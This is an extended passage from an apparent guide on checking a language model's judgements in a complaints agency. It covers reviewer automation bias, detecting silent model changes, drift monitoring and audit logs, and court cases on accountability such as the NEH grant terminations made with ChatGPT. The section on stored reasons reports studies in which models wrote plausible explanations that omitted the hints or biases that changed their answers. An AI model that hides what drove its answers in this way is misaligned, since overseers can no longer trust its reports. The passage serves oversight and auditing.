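$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. A unanimous "no" from ten models should therefore reassure the agency much less than it seems to.

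The agency can measure how much the two models' errors overlap on its own question by giving the second-stage candidate hazards that people found and the first model missed. If a stronger model misses 10% of hazards in general and its errors are independent of the first model's, it would miss about 5 of September's 47. If it repeated the first model's errors at the rate Rao and Callison-Burch found for Jev's most confident errors, it would miss 45, and the agency would be paying for a second stage that caught only 2 of them.

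### Will a person catch the mistake?

A person is the natural alternative when models make the same mistakes. She can phone the customer, inspect the returned heater or remember a similar fault from last year. She is also less likely to interpret a case the way a model does, so her mistakes should overlap less with the model's.

But people miss things too, even things they have written down themselves. In the Texas data, officers attributed 732 injury and fatal crashes a year to phone use in the form's coded fields, and Rafe and Das estimate that the officers' written accounts describe another 1,334. When people checked a sample of crashes where Jev had found phone use in the account but the coded fields did not record it, they confirmed 90%.

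A reviewer who has seen the model's answer is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and automated cockpits. In the agency's case, a reader who sees "no hazard, 97%" above a letter may skim the letter for confirmation and miss the browning plug.

The studies of Jev don't measure this effect. The people who judged the crash reports couldn't see Jev's answers, and neither could the person who settled disputed verdicts for Li and colleagues. That was right for producing reference labels, but the results don't show how reviewers decide when they can see a verdict. In their review budget, Rafe and Das likewise count the records that somebody must open and assume that whoever opens one will decide correctly.

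That assumption also lies behind the cut-off of 0.02. If a reviewer recognises only a share $r$ of the hazards she reads, reviewing a letter prevents a cost of $50pr$ instead of $50p$, and the cut-off becomes

$$p > \frac{1}{50r}$$

The threshold rises to 0.025 at $r = 0.8$ and to 0.05 at $r = 0.4$. Fewer cases then qualify for review, because each review achieves less. It would usually be better to find out why reviewers miss so much than to review fewer cases.

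An imperfect reviewer still catches some mistakes, and she may notice a pattern nobody asked the model about, such as six letters about the same plug. But having a reviewer can also make people less careful. Managers may accept a weaker model because a person checks its work, while the reviewer may assume that the model is usually right. The VA said in its defence that staff had reviewed every contract on the list, but that doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes they would have noticed.

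Workload matters too. At the corrected cut-off, the agency's staff would read 1,000 letters a month, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. Almost half of those letters would report hazards, so readers would stay alert. A cut-off that also included the 3,000 letters with an observed hazard rate of 1% would add 150 hours of reading, during which staff would find a hazard about once every five hours. Their attention would very likely slip at times.

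### Reading before or after seeing the model's answer

The agency can show reviewers the model's answer from the start, or have them record their own answer first. Seeing the model's answer first can help reviewers catch the hazards it flagged but make them worse at catching those it missed. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 letters report hazards, and the model flags 900 and misses 100. A reviewer reading alone catches 85% of each group. If she sees the model's answer first, she agrees with 98% of its correct flags but overturns only 40% of its misses.

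| Procedure | Caught among the model's 900 | Caught among the model's 100 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person reads alone | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| She sees the model's answer first | 882 | 40 | 922 |
| She answers first, and a colleague settles disagreements | 900 | 85 | 985 |

Seeing the answer first improves the total, because it reminds her of hazards she would have overlooked. But she catches fewer than half as many of the model's mistakes as she would alone, and catching those is the purpose of oversight. A manager who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the review works well. If the agency sends her only letters that the model answered with "no", she gets no reminders of hazards and still misses more of the model's mistakes than she would alone.

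Answering first gives the best result here, though this generously assumes that the colleague always decides correctly. It takes more work, since the person must read every letter properly and someone else must settle the disagreements. To reduce that work, the software could highlight the sentence that the model rates most relevant and hide the verdict until she has answered. The highlight would still direct her attention, so she might miss a danger mentioned elsewhere in the letter.

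Real reviewers may behave differently from these invented ones, but the agency can test its own. It takes 200 old letters that report known hazards but that the model answered with "no", and mixes them into the normal work. For a random half, reviewers see the model's answer first, and for the rest they record their own answer before seeing it. With 100 letters in each group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 75%. If a few people do all the reading, the test needs more letters, because one careless reader could account for much of the difference.

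When reviewers answer before seeing the model's answer, the software should store their first answer, the model's answer and the final decision separately. Staff can then count how often a reviewer changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's, and how often she changed a wrong answer to a right one. If she changes her answer often and usually for the worse, the agency should stop showing her the model's answers.

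## How is a model's judgement checked after it goes into use?

All the tests so far describe the system as it was when staff ran them. A model that missed one hazard in ten in September may miss one in five by March, even if nobody at the agency has touched it. This kind of change is called drift, and it can start in four places:

- The supplier changes the model, or retires it and moves customers to another.
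- The letters change, because customers buy new products or start writing through a web form that cuts them off at 1,000 characters.
- Somebody at the agency edits the prompt, perhaps to stop a run of false alarms about hot grill plates.
- The meaning of "hazard" moves. Managers decide after a poisoning that flaking paint counts, and some labels that were right in September become wrong.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further sources of change in larger systems, such as the documents a model searches and the tools it uses. The agency can date its own edits to the prompt and codebook, and its staff can read the letters. The supplier's changes are the hardest to notice because they happen on computers outside the agency.

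### Changes behind the interface

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and 500 of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

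The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. Its replies averaged 638 characters in March but about 4 in June, when it almost always answered that the number was not prime. Answering that way scores about 50% on a test that is half primes, but would score nearly 100% on a test with no primes.

OpenAI offered these as two separate, dated versions, so the study doesn't show a secret change. But many customers use an alias, a general name that the supplier points to whichever version is current. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

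The agency should use a dated model name if it can, though this protects it only partly. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine suppliers on what they disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a way to tie requests to one exact version, and only two published a list of the version each alias currently refers to. None published anything that would let an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety documents. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

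A supplier can also change the hidden instructions, filters or hardware around a model without changing the model's name. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Detecting a silent change

Customers can look for such changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do it with the one-letter prompt "x". They ask for a single token of output, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from call to call, so the method averages them over several calls and compares the averages from two dates:

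$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on the two dates, and $n$ is the number of tokens. To test whether $S$ is unusually large, software repeatedly shuffles the calls from both dates into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

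The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some of them barely different from the original. The method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915, and running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Asking 100 algebra questions instead gave an AUC of 0.878, and doing that every hour would cost $332 a year.

They then watched 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody knows how many of these were real. Of the providers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. Almost all the suspected changes affected open models that other companies host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services.

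Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach return log probabilities. To detect changes to models on the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but for these it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the switching stops.

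The method works in three steps:

1. Software sends many short prompts three times each and keeps five that give more than one answer.
2. It sends each of the five 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
3. At each later check, it sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with that mix.

If the model hasn't changed and the two tokens are equally likely, one prompt will still give three identical answers a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do so in only about one check in 1,000, because $(1/4)^5 = 1/1024$.

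In tests on altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 for $67 with the best rival that reads only text. Of the 53 real services the researchers monitored, 8 showed a lasting change within 23 days. In one case, the public changelog confirmed that the host had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The services were among the cheapest on the market, so the same rate may not apply to a large supplier's main model.

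If the agency uses an open model on a supplier's computers, it can also run its own copy and compare the two, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest supplier could try to recognise the test queries and send only those to the right model. Old complaint letters mixed into the day's post would be much harder to recognise as tests than the query "x".

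None of these methods shows whether the agency's judgements have become worse. *You've Changed* (2025) presents detection mainly as a starting point for developers investigating why their application has started to behave differently. After an alarm, the agency still has to send its labelled letters to the model again.

With a cheap model, it could do that every day. At Jev's price, 500 letters of 500 tokens each would cost about one cent a day, or less than $4 a year. Staff could also watch the average of Jev's probabilities, which might shift before any answers changed. This would be sensible because Jev is new and, as Tang and Zheng point out, nobody yet knows how stable it is from one version to the next.

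### Comparing two versions on the same letters

Suppose the supplier announces a new version, and staff run the old and new ones on the same 500 labelled letters:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 442 | 30 | 472 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 454 | 46 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 94.4% to 90.8%. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, staff can ignore the 458 letters that both versions got right or both got wrong, since those don't favour either version. Only one version was right on each of the other 42 letters. If the versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the right one on any of these letters, so each should be right on about 21.

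McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If $b$ letters went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, then:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{42} \approx 7.7$$

The usual threshold is 3.84, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the versions were equally good, a value of 7.7 or more would occur about once in 180 tests, so the new version is very probably worse on letters like these. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.1 to 6.1 points. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of 500 letters, the same scores would give a wider interval, 0.4 to 6.8 points, because one sample might happen to contain harder letters.

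Some answers change even when the same version runs twice, but those changes should split about evenly, so the test allows for them.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out here too, so $\chi^2$ would be 0 if 40 letters got worse and 40 got better. Staff should therefore also report the share of letters whose outcome changes, which *RADE* (2026) defines as a drift statistic:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

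Here $g(x)$ is the outcome a version gives for letter $x$. In the example, if the only answers are "yes" and "no", $D$ is 42/500, or 8.4%. With "cannot tell" as a third option, $D$ could be higher, because a letter can also move from one wrong answer to another. As *RADE* stresses, a change isn't a failure in itself, but it identifies the letters somebody should look at.

Which 30 letters the new version newly gets wrong matters more than the total. If all 30 are harmless letters that it now flags, inspectors will waste some time. But if the set contains 100 hazards, 24 of the 30 letters are hazards that the new version now misses, and none of the 12 improvements is a hazard, sensitivity falls by 24 points while accuracy falls by only 3.6. Staff should compare the two versions separately on hazards and non-hazards.

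*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a routine for testing new model versions. The organisation sets limits for each category of risk in advance, runs every test item several times, and stores the results with the prompt and model versions. If a new version breaks a limit, staff change the prompt or switch to another arrangement before adopting the new version. The organisation can use the same routine to test its own edits to the prompt. The routine works less well when the supplier retires the old version, because the organisation can then prepare for the change but can't refuse it.

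### Why fixed letters are not enough

A fixed test set makes it easy to compare two versions, but it gradually stops resembling the incoming letters. A set of 500 letters from September can't include any about a faulty product that goes on sale in November. Staff also see the same failures each time and adjust the prompt to fix them, so the score on those letters may rise while the system gets no better at new ones. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one.

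At the agency, staff could label 200 new letters a month, drawn at random from both the flagged and the unflagged ones. At three minutes each, that takes 10 hours. Together, the two sets also help to locate the cause of a problem:

| Fixed letters | Fresh letters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors | More errors | The model or the prompt has changed |
| No change | More errors | The post has changed |
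| More errors | No change | The model has changed in a way that this month's post hardly shows |
| No change | No change, but inspectors complain | The labels no longer match what people mean by "hazard" |

These are only starting points, because two things can change at once. The last row is the easiest to overlook, because if managers decide that flaking paint is a hazard but nobody updates the codebook, the model and the labellers will go on agreeing with each other. Once somebody updates it, staff have to relabel the fixed set.

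### Looking at the tally every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk only if staff run it once, at a time they fixed in advance. If they keep a running tally as new labels arrive and raise the alarm the first time a test gives a bad result, the risk of a false alarm rises with every test. It is about 19% if they test the tally after each of ten equal batches, and about 37% if they test it after each of 100.

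A common industry practice is to repeat such a test on the most recent results whenever a new result arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Anytime-valid methods keep the risk below a chosen limit however often people look. One way to build them is to imagine betting against the claim that all is well. Suppose the agency accepts an error rate of up to 6%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each letter that people check:

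$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(x_t - 0.06)\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 1$, each error multiplies the stake by 1.94, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.94. If the error rate is 6%, the bet is fair, because $0.06 \times 1.94 + 0.94 \times 0.94 = 1$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore check the stake after every letter and raise the alarm at 20, and its total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

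After 100 letters with 6 errors, the stake would have fallen to about 0.16. With 13 errors instead, it would be about 25, so the alarm would already have gone off. If the error rate doubled to 12%, the stake would typically take about 120 letters to reach 20. A single test at a well-chosen moment would usually need fewer letters, but nobody knows in advance when the model will change.

Li uses two such bets to separate the causes of an alarm. In his setting, a company has one model grade another's answers, and the grades may fall because the product has become worse or because the grader has changed. The grader also regularly marks a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. These answers and the human marks stay the same, so only a change in the grader can shift the gap between its marks and the human ones. If the alarm on the fixed set goes off before the main alarm or soon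 after it, the method attributes the main alarm to a change in the grader.

When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When he made the grading instructions stricter instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. If the grader doesn't mark the fixed set often enough, the main alarm can go off long before the other one, and the method will wrongly identify the product as the cause. At the agency, the fixed letters would serve as the fixed set.

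### Choosing which letters people check

Staff may want an estimate that they can read at any time, as well as an alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate an average of the human labels, such as how often people say "yes", for items that arrive one at a time. Cheap models judge every item, and people can label only a limited share, such as a fifth.

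The method uses the labels collected so far to predict how uncertain each item's human label is, and sets the chance of a human check in proportion to that uncertainty. If a letter has a 50% chance of a human "yes", its label has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a 1% chance, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the first letter is about five times as likely to go to a person. Every letter has at least a fixed minimum chance of being checked. The estimate then weights the human labels to correct for these unequal chances, as with the stratified samples earlier.

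The result is a confidence sequence, a range that software updates after every item. The probability that *all* the ranges contain the true average is at least 95%, so staff can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. This guarantee holds even if the models are biased, as with the earlier corrections based on random samples.

Gao and colleagues tried their method on three collections. It needed about 870 human labels to estimate, to within a range 10 points wide, how often DeepSeek V4 Pro agrees with people about which of two answers is better, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. For the same width, their method needed 483 labels instead of 566 on the political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 on the share of headlines with misinformation.

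In a simulation, sending people the items on which the models disagreed did markedly worse than choosing items at random, and sending those on which the models were uncertain did no better than random. The uncertainty that matters is in the human label, and models can disagree on a letter that every trained person would label the same way.

The agency should use this method with care. All three averages were between 52% and 62%, so the results don't show how much the method would save on hazards, which make up under 5% of the letters. A range 10 points wide would also be useless for a rate that low. More importantly, the guarantee assumes that the items keep coming from the same population and that the human labels are right. The method gives a sound estimate while nothing changes, but it doesn't detect drift. The agency should start a new sequence after a new version or a new season's products.

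### What a record has to hold

Samples show how the system performs overall. If a heater catches fire, somebody will want to know what happened to one particular letter. Rerunning the model months later won't settle that, because the supplier may have retired it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging much more than prompts and replies, including the origin of the data, the model version, policy decisions and people's approvals. For a letter that the agency's model wrongly left unflagged, a sufficient record might look like this:

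| What to keep | Example | What staff can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the model received it | The letter's text, 1,840 characters, nothing cut off | Whether the sentence about the plug reached the model |
| Prompt | Version 7 | Whether somebody had changed the instructions |
| Option set | A = hazard, B = no hazard, C = cannot tell, in that order, codebook edition 3 | Which names, definitions and order the model saw |
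| Model version | The supplier's dated name, the settings and the time of the call | Whether a known fault or update affected it |
| Probabilities | A 0.01, B 0.97, C 0.02 | How close the call was |
| Threshold | A person reads the letter if A is 0.02 or more | Whether the code applied the agency's rule |
| Reviewer | None | Whether a person saw the letter, and what she first answered |
| Final action | Ordinary queue, 14 October | What the judgement led to |

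In this example, the whole letter reached the model and the code applied the rule correctly, so the fault lies in the model's probability or in the cut-off. If A had been 0.03 and the letter had still gone to the ordinary queue, the fault would lie in the code. If the letter had been shortened, as the VA's contracts were, and the model had not received the sentence about the plug, a better model would have made the same mistake.

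The agency should record both the model name in the request and the name the supplier returns with the answer, because an alias alone does not identify the exact version. Every study of Jev that gives a version reports it as 1.13, but only two record the dated snapshot. The record should also state how the software got the probabilities. Tang and Zheng cite earlier work in which the probabilities of a model's first token disagreed with the answer it then wrote.

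The agency also needs these records for the letters it didn't flag, since those are where a missed hazard causes harm. A system designed only to list hazards would leave those letters out.

### What a stored reason can prove

Many systems also ask the model to explain its answer, and keep the explanation in the record. The explanation is more text generated by the model, and it is not guaranteed to describe what led to the answer, even though it may name the sentence that seems to have decided the case.

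Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, when GPT-3.5 was asked in March 2023 whether a number was prime, it tended to write "No" first and then work through the steps. For 17,077, it correctly concluded from the steps that the number is prime, which contradicted its answer.

A model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer, even when it gives the reasons first. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts that biased them towards certain answers. In one version, the right answer in the worked examples was always "A", and in another the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy over 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible reasons for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

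Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but the agency shouldn't assume so without testing them.

Staff can run a small version of the experiment on the letters they receive. If the model cites the browning plug to explain a "yes", they can delete that sentence and give the model the letter again. If the answer is still "yes", the sentence wasn't necessary, perhaps because another sentence was enough on its own. Staff can also add something irrelevant, such as a threat to call a newspaper. If that turns a "no" into a "yes" and the explanation mentions only the plug, the explanation omits what changed the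 answer.

A stored explanation proves what the model wrote at the time. It can expose a mistake, such as mentioning a kettle when the customer's letter is about a heater, or point a reviewer to a passage worth reading. It can't prove that the stated reason affected the answer, or that something unstated, such as the customer's name, didn't. An explanation that staff request months later is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it then rather than when it gave the answer.

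### Privacy and cost

Complaint letters contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and every extra copy could leak. The survey of vulnerabilities lists logs that contain secrets among the ways these systems fail. If the model writes in an explanation that a customer "seems confused", the agency also holds an unverified remark about her health.

Keeping records requires little storage. A 500-token letter is about 2 kilobytes, so a month's letters come to roughly 20 megabytes, and the agency needs to store each version of the prompt only once.

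Instead of a second copy of each letter, the log can hold a reference to the case file and a hash, a short code that software calculates from the letter's text. If anyone changes the letter, the hash no longer matches. This works only if the model received exactly the text in the file. If software shortened or cleaned the letter first, the agency has to keep the altered version or the exact program that made it. A hash also can't restore a deleted letter.

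The agency might therefore delete the explanations after a few weeks, let only a few staff open the full records, and keep the other fields for as long as a customer could reasonably complain, or longer if the law requires. Early deletion protects customers' privacy, but it can remove the only evidence that a customer reported the fault before the fire.

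## Who is answerable for a decision that rests on a model's judgement?

With a full record, staff can work out why the heater letter stayed in the ordinary queue. The customer will also want to know who has to answer for it. The agency could blame the company that built the model, the company could blame the agency's prompt, and both could blame an employee who was supposed to be checking. An American judge dealt with similar excuses in a 2026 case about humanities grants.

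### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that helps pay for books, archives, exhibitions and research. Normally, experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council of mostly private citizens advises, and the chairperson decides. The agency had hardly ever taken back a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cases. In the first three days of April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

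Grantees and scholarly associations sued. In May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the grant terminations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her account of the facts shows how a one-word answer from ChatGPT could end a grant.

NEH staff had first rated each grant made under President Biden low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two young members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had administered grants or judged a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

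Fox next gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, add an explanation and stay under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI in the prompt, and he acknowledged that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't open the applications.

Almost anything can "relate at all" to an undefined term. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a project to digitise old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. It was also yes for a whaling museum that wanted to make its new pavilion an "inclusive" experience for visitors. A keyword list makes a similar mistake when it flags a customer who was shocked by the price of a repair. McMahon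 found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether any of the explanations made sense.

By law, the decision belonged to Michael McDonald, then the acting chairperson. DOGE gave him lists with a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale" for each grant, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. He later testified that he hadn't known this and didn't consider AI a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales, he disagreed with several.

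McDonald did object at the time. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants should continue if the rationale made clear that they had no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

In the version of the notice that McMahon quotes, the grantee learns that the grant no longer serves "the agency's needs and priorities", but not that anyone had classed it as DEI or used ChatGPT to do so. The Boston Symphony Orchestra could hardly reply that its recordings had nothing to do with DEI if it didn't know they had been classed that way. Some grantees had already made commitments that depended on the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor with a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft, says in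 her complaint that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job.

An agency that defends a decision in court has to produce the material on which it based the decision. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, the keyword search or the criteria for choosing grants. After the court ordered it to look again, it produced about 3,700 more, including Fox's spreadsheets with the descriptions, the answers and the explanations. So a fairly good log of the model's judgements had existed all along, but it wasn't in the official file on the decision. An agency that keeps its model's logs on a contractor's computer or in an analyst's own folder could easily leave them out of the official file too.

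### What the judge decided and what she said about ChatGPT

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government ended grants because it associated them with views it disliked, or with the previous administration. The First Amendment to the US constitution forbids this when a programme funds private expression.
- **Equal protection.** It used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons for ending grants.
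- **Lack of authority.** Congress had given the power over grants to the NEH's chairperson, and had given DOGE none.

None of these depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong but wrote that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because ending grants on that basis was itself the injury. The ruling would have been the same if the model had been perfectly accurate, or if a team of experts had labelled every grant by hand. Her equal protection ruling also covered Fox's keyword list, an explicit computation that anyone could inspect and rerun.

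Testing with reference labels and random samples can show that a model answers a question well, but not that the organisation is allowed to act on the answer. Somebody has to settle whether acting on it is allowed before anyone writes a codebook.

The grantees also argued that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", which is a ground for setting aside an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. Ruling on this claim would have meant judging the method itself: the undefined term, the short descriptions and the unchecked answers. McMahon didn't rule on it, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful whether her court could hear it and because the grantees had already won on other grounds. National Law Review's *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall* (2026) treats her criticism of the use of AI as a finding about arbitrary agency action, but the ruling doesn't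 establish that using a model carelessly is unlawful in itself. A grantee who lost money through the same method, but for a reason that the law permits, couldn't rely on this ruling.

In her best-known passage on AI, McMahon rejected the government's suggestion that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. She replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She added that courts punish lawyers whose briefs contain citations invented by AI, even though those lawyers could try the same excuse. The passage carries more weight than a passing comment because it rejects an argument that the government relied on. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), published by the Free Speech Center at MTSU, suggests that the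 passage could set a precedent for other cases about AI, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

ChatGPT's explanations also counted against the government. In hundreds of cases, the only reason given for the "yes" was the grant's focus on a particular race, sex or religion. For a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black Americans were killed after the Civil War, the explanation was that the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, because the film was "focused on a singular race". If an organisation adopts a stored explanation and acts on it, the explanation can be good evidence of the organisation's reasons, even though it can't prove what led the model to its answer (see the previous section).

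McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have given Fox grounds for cancelling grants because it inferred that he wanted them. That is plausible, since the question was leading. But she cites no test of this explanation, such as asking about the same grants in neutral words, and her ruling doesn't depend on it.

The grantees won, but they may have to go to another court to claim the money. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform everyone affected, but said she was not ordering it to pay immediately. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, the NEH had begun restoring grants by the end of June. In late July, Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear when the money would arrive. Neither account mentions an appeal.

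A separate case could still affect the free speech ground. McMahon relied partly on *Thakur v. Trump*, in which an appeal court protected University of California researchers' grants. RadarOnline's *Trump and Pete Hegseth Dealt Supreme Court Blow* (2026) reports that the government has asked the Supreme Court to overturn that ruling, but RadarOnline is a celebrity news site, so the report needs confirming. The finding that DOGE had no authority over the grants rests on different law, so it could stand even if the Supreme Court agreed with the government.

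### Deployers and suppliers

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had already rejected the excuse that the machine was to blame in a much smaller case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

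This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned wrong information given to a customer, not a judgement about him. The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, which requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and found that Air Canada hadn't. It didn't need to know what kind of software the chatbot was. If the complaints agency tells a customer that her heater is safe because a model answered "no", a similar argument might apply, although the rules for suing public bodies differ from those for companies.

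It is less settled whether the supplier is answerable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected each time. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleges that its software did work that an employer's own staff would otherwise do, by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

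Lin distinguished a product that takes part in choosing candidates from one that merely carries out criteria the employer has set. This is close to the distinction between semantic judgement and explicit computation. On her reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets isn't answerable for the formula a customer types in, but a company whose product decides who looks suitable might be.

If the complaints agency buys access to a general model and writes its own question, codebook and cut-off, the supplier has little say in what counts as a hazard. If it buys a finished "hazard detector", whose maker chose the definition and the cut-off, the maker has taken over part of the agency's work and has a weaker case for staying out of a dispute. Either way, the agency remains answerable to the customer. A contract can make the supplier repay the agency for a loss, but it can't normally remove the customer's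 claim against the agency.

Responsibility can also move from the supplier to the deployer. Under article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the party that develops a system or puts it on the market. An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore have to meet the same duties as a company that sells recruitment software.

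### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Organisations often say that a model only recommends and a person decides. The government made a similar claim about DOGE. It had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", and in this one it maintained that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon looked at what DOGE and McDonald had each been able to do, and called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf". DOGE had drawn up the lists, overruled his objections and sent the notices, and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't.

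Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to allow an organisation to avoid this rule by adding a person at the end of the process.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have faced a bank that couldn't explain the score and a scoring company that said it hadn't decided anything.

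US federal guidance uses a third wording. In a memorandum dated 3 April 2025 (M-25-21), the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

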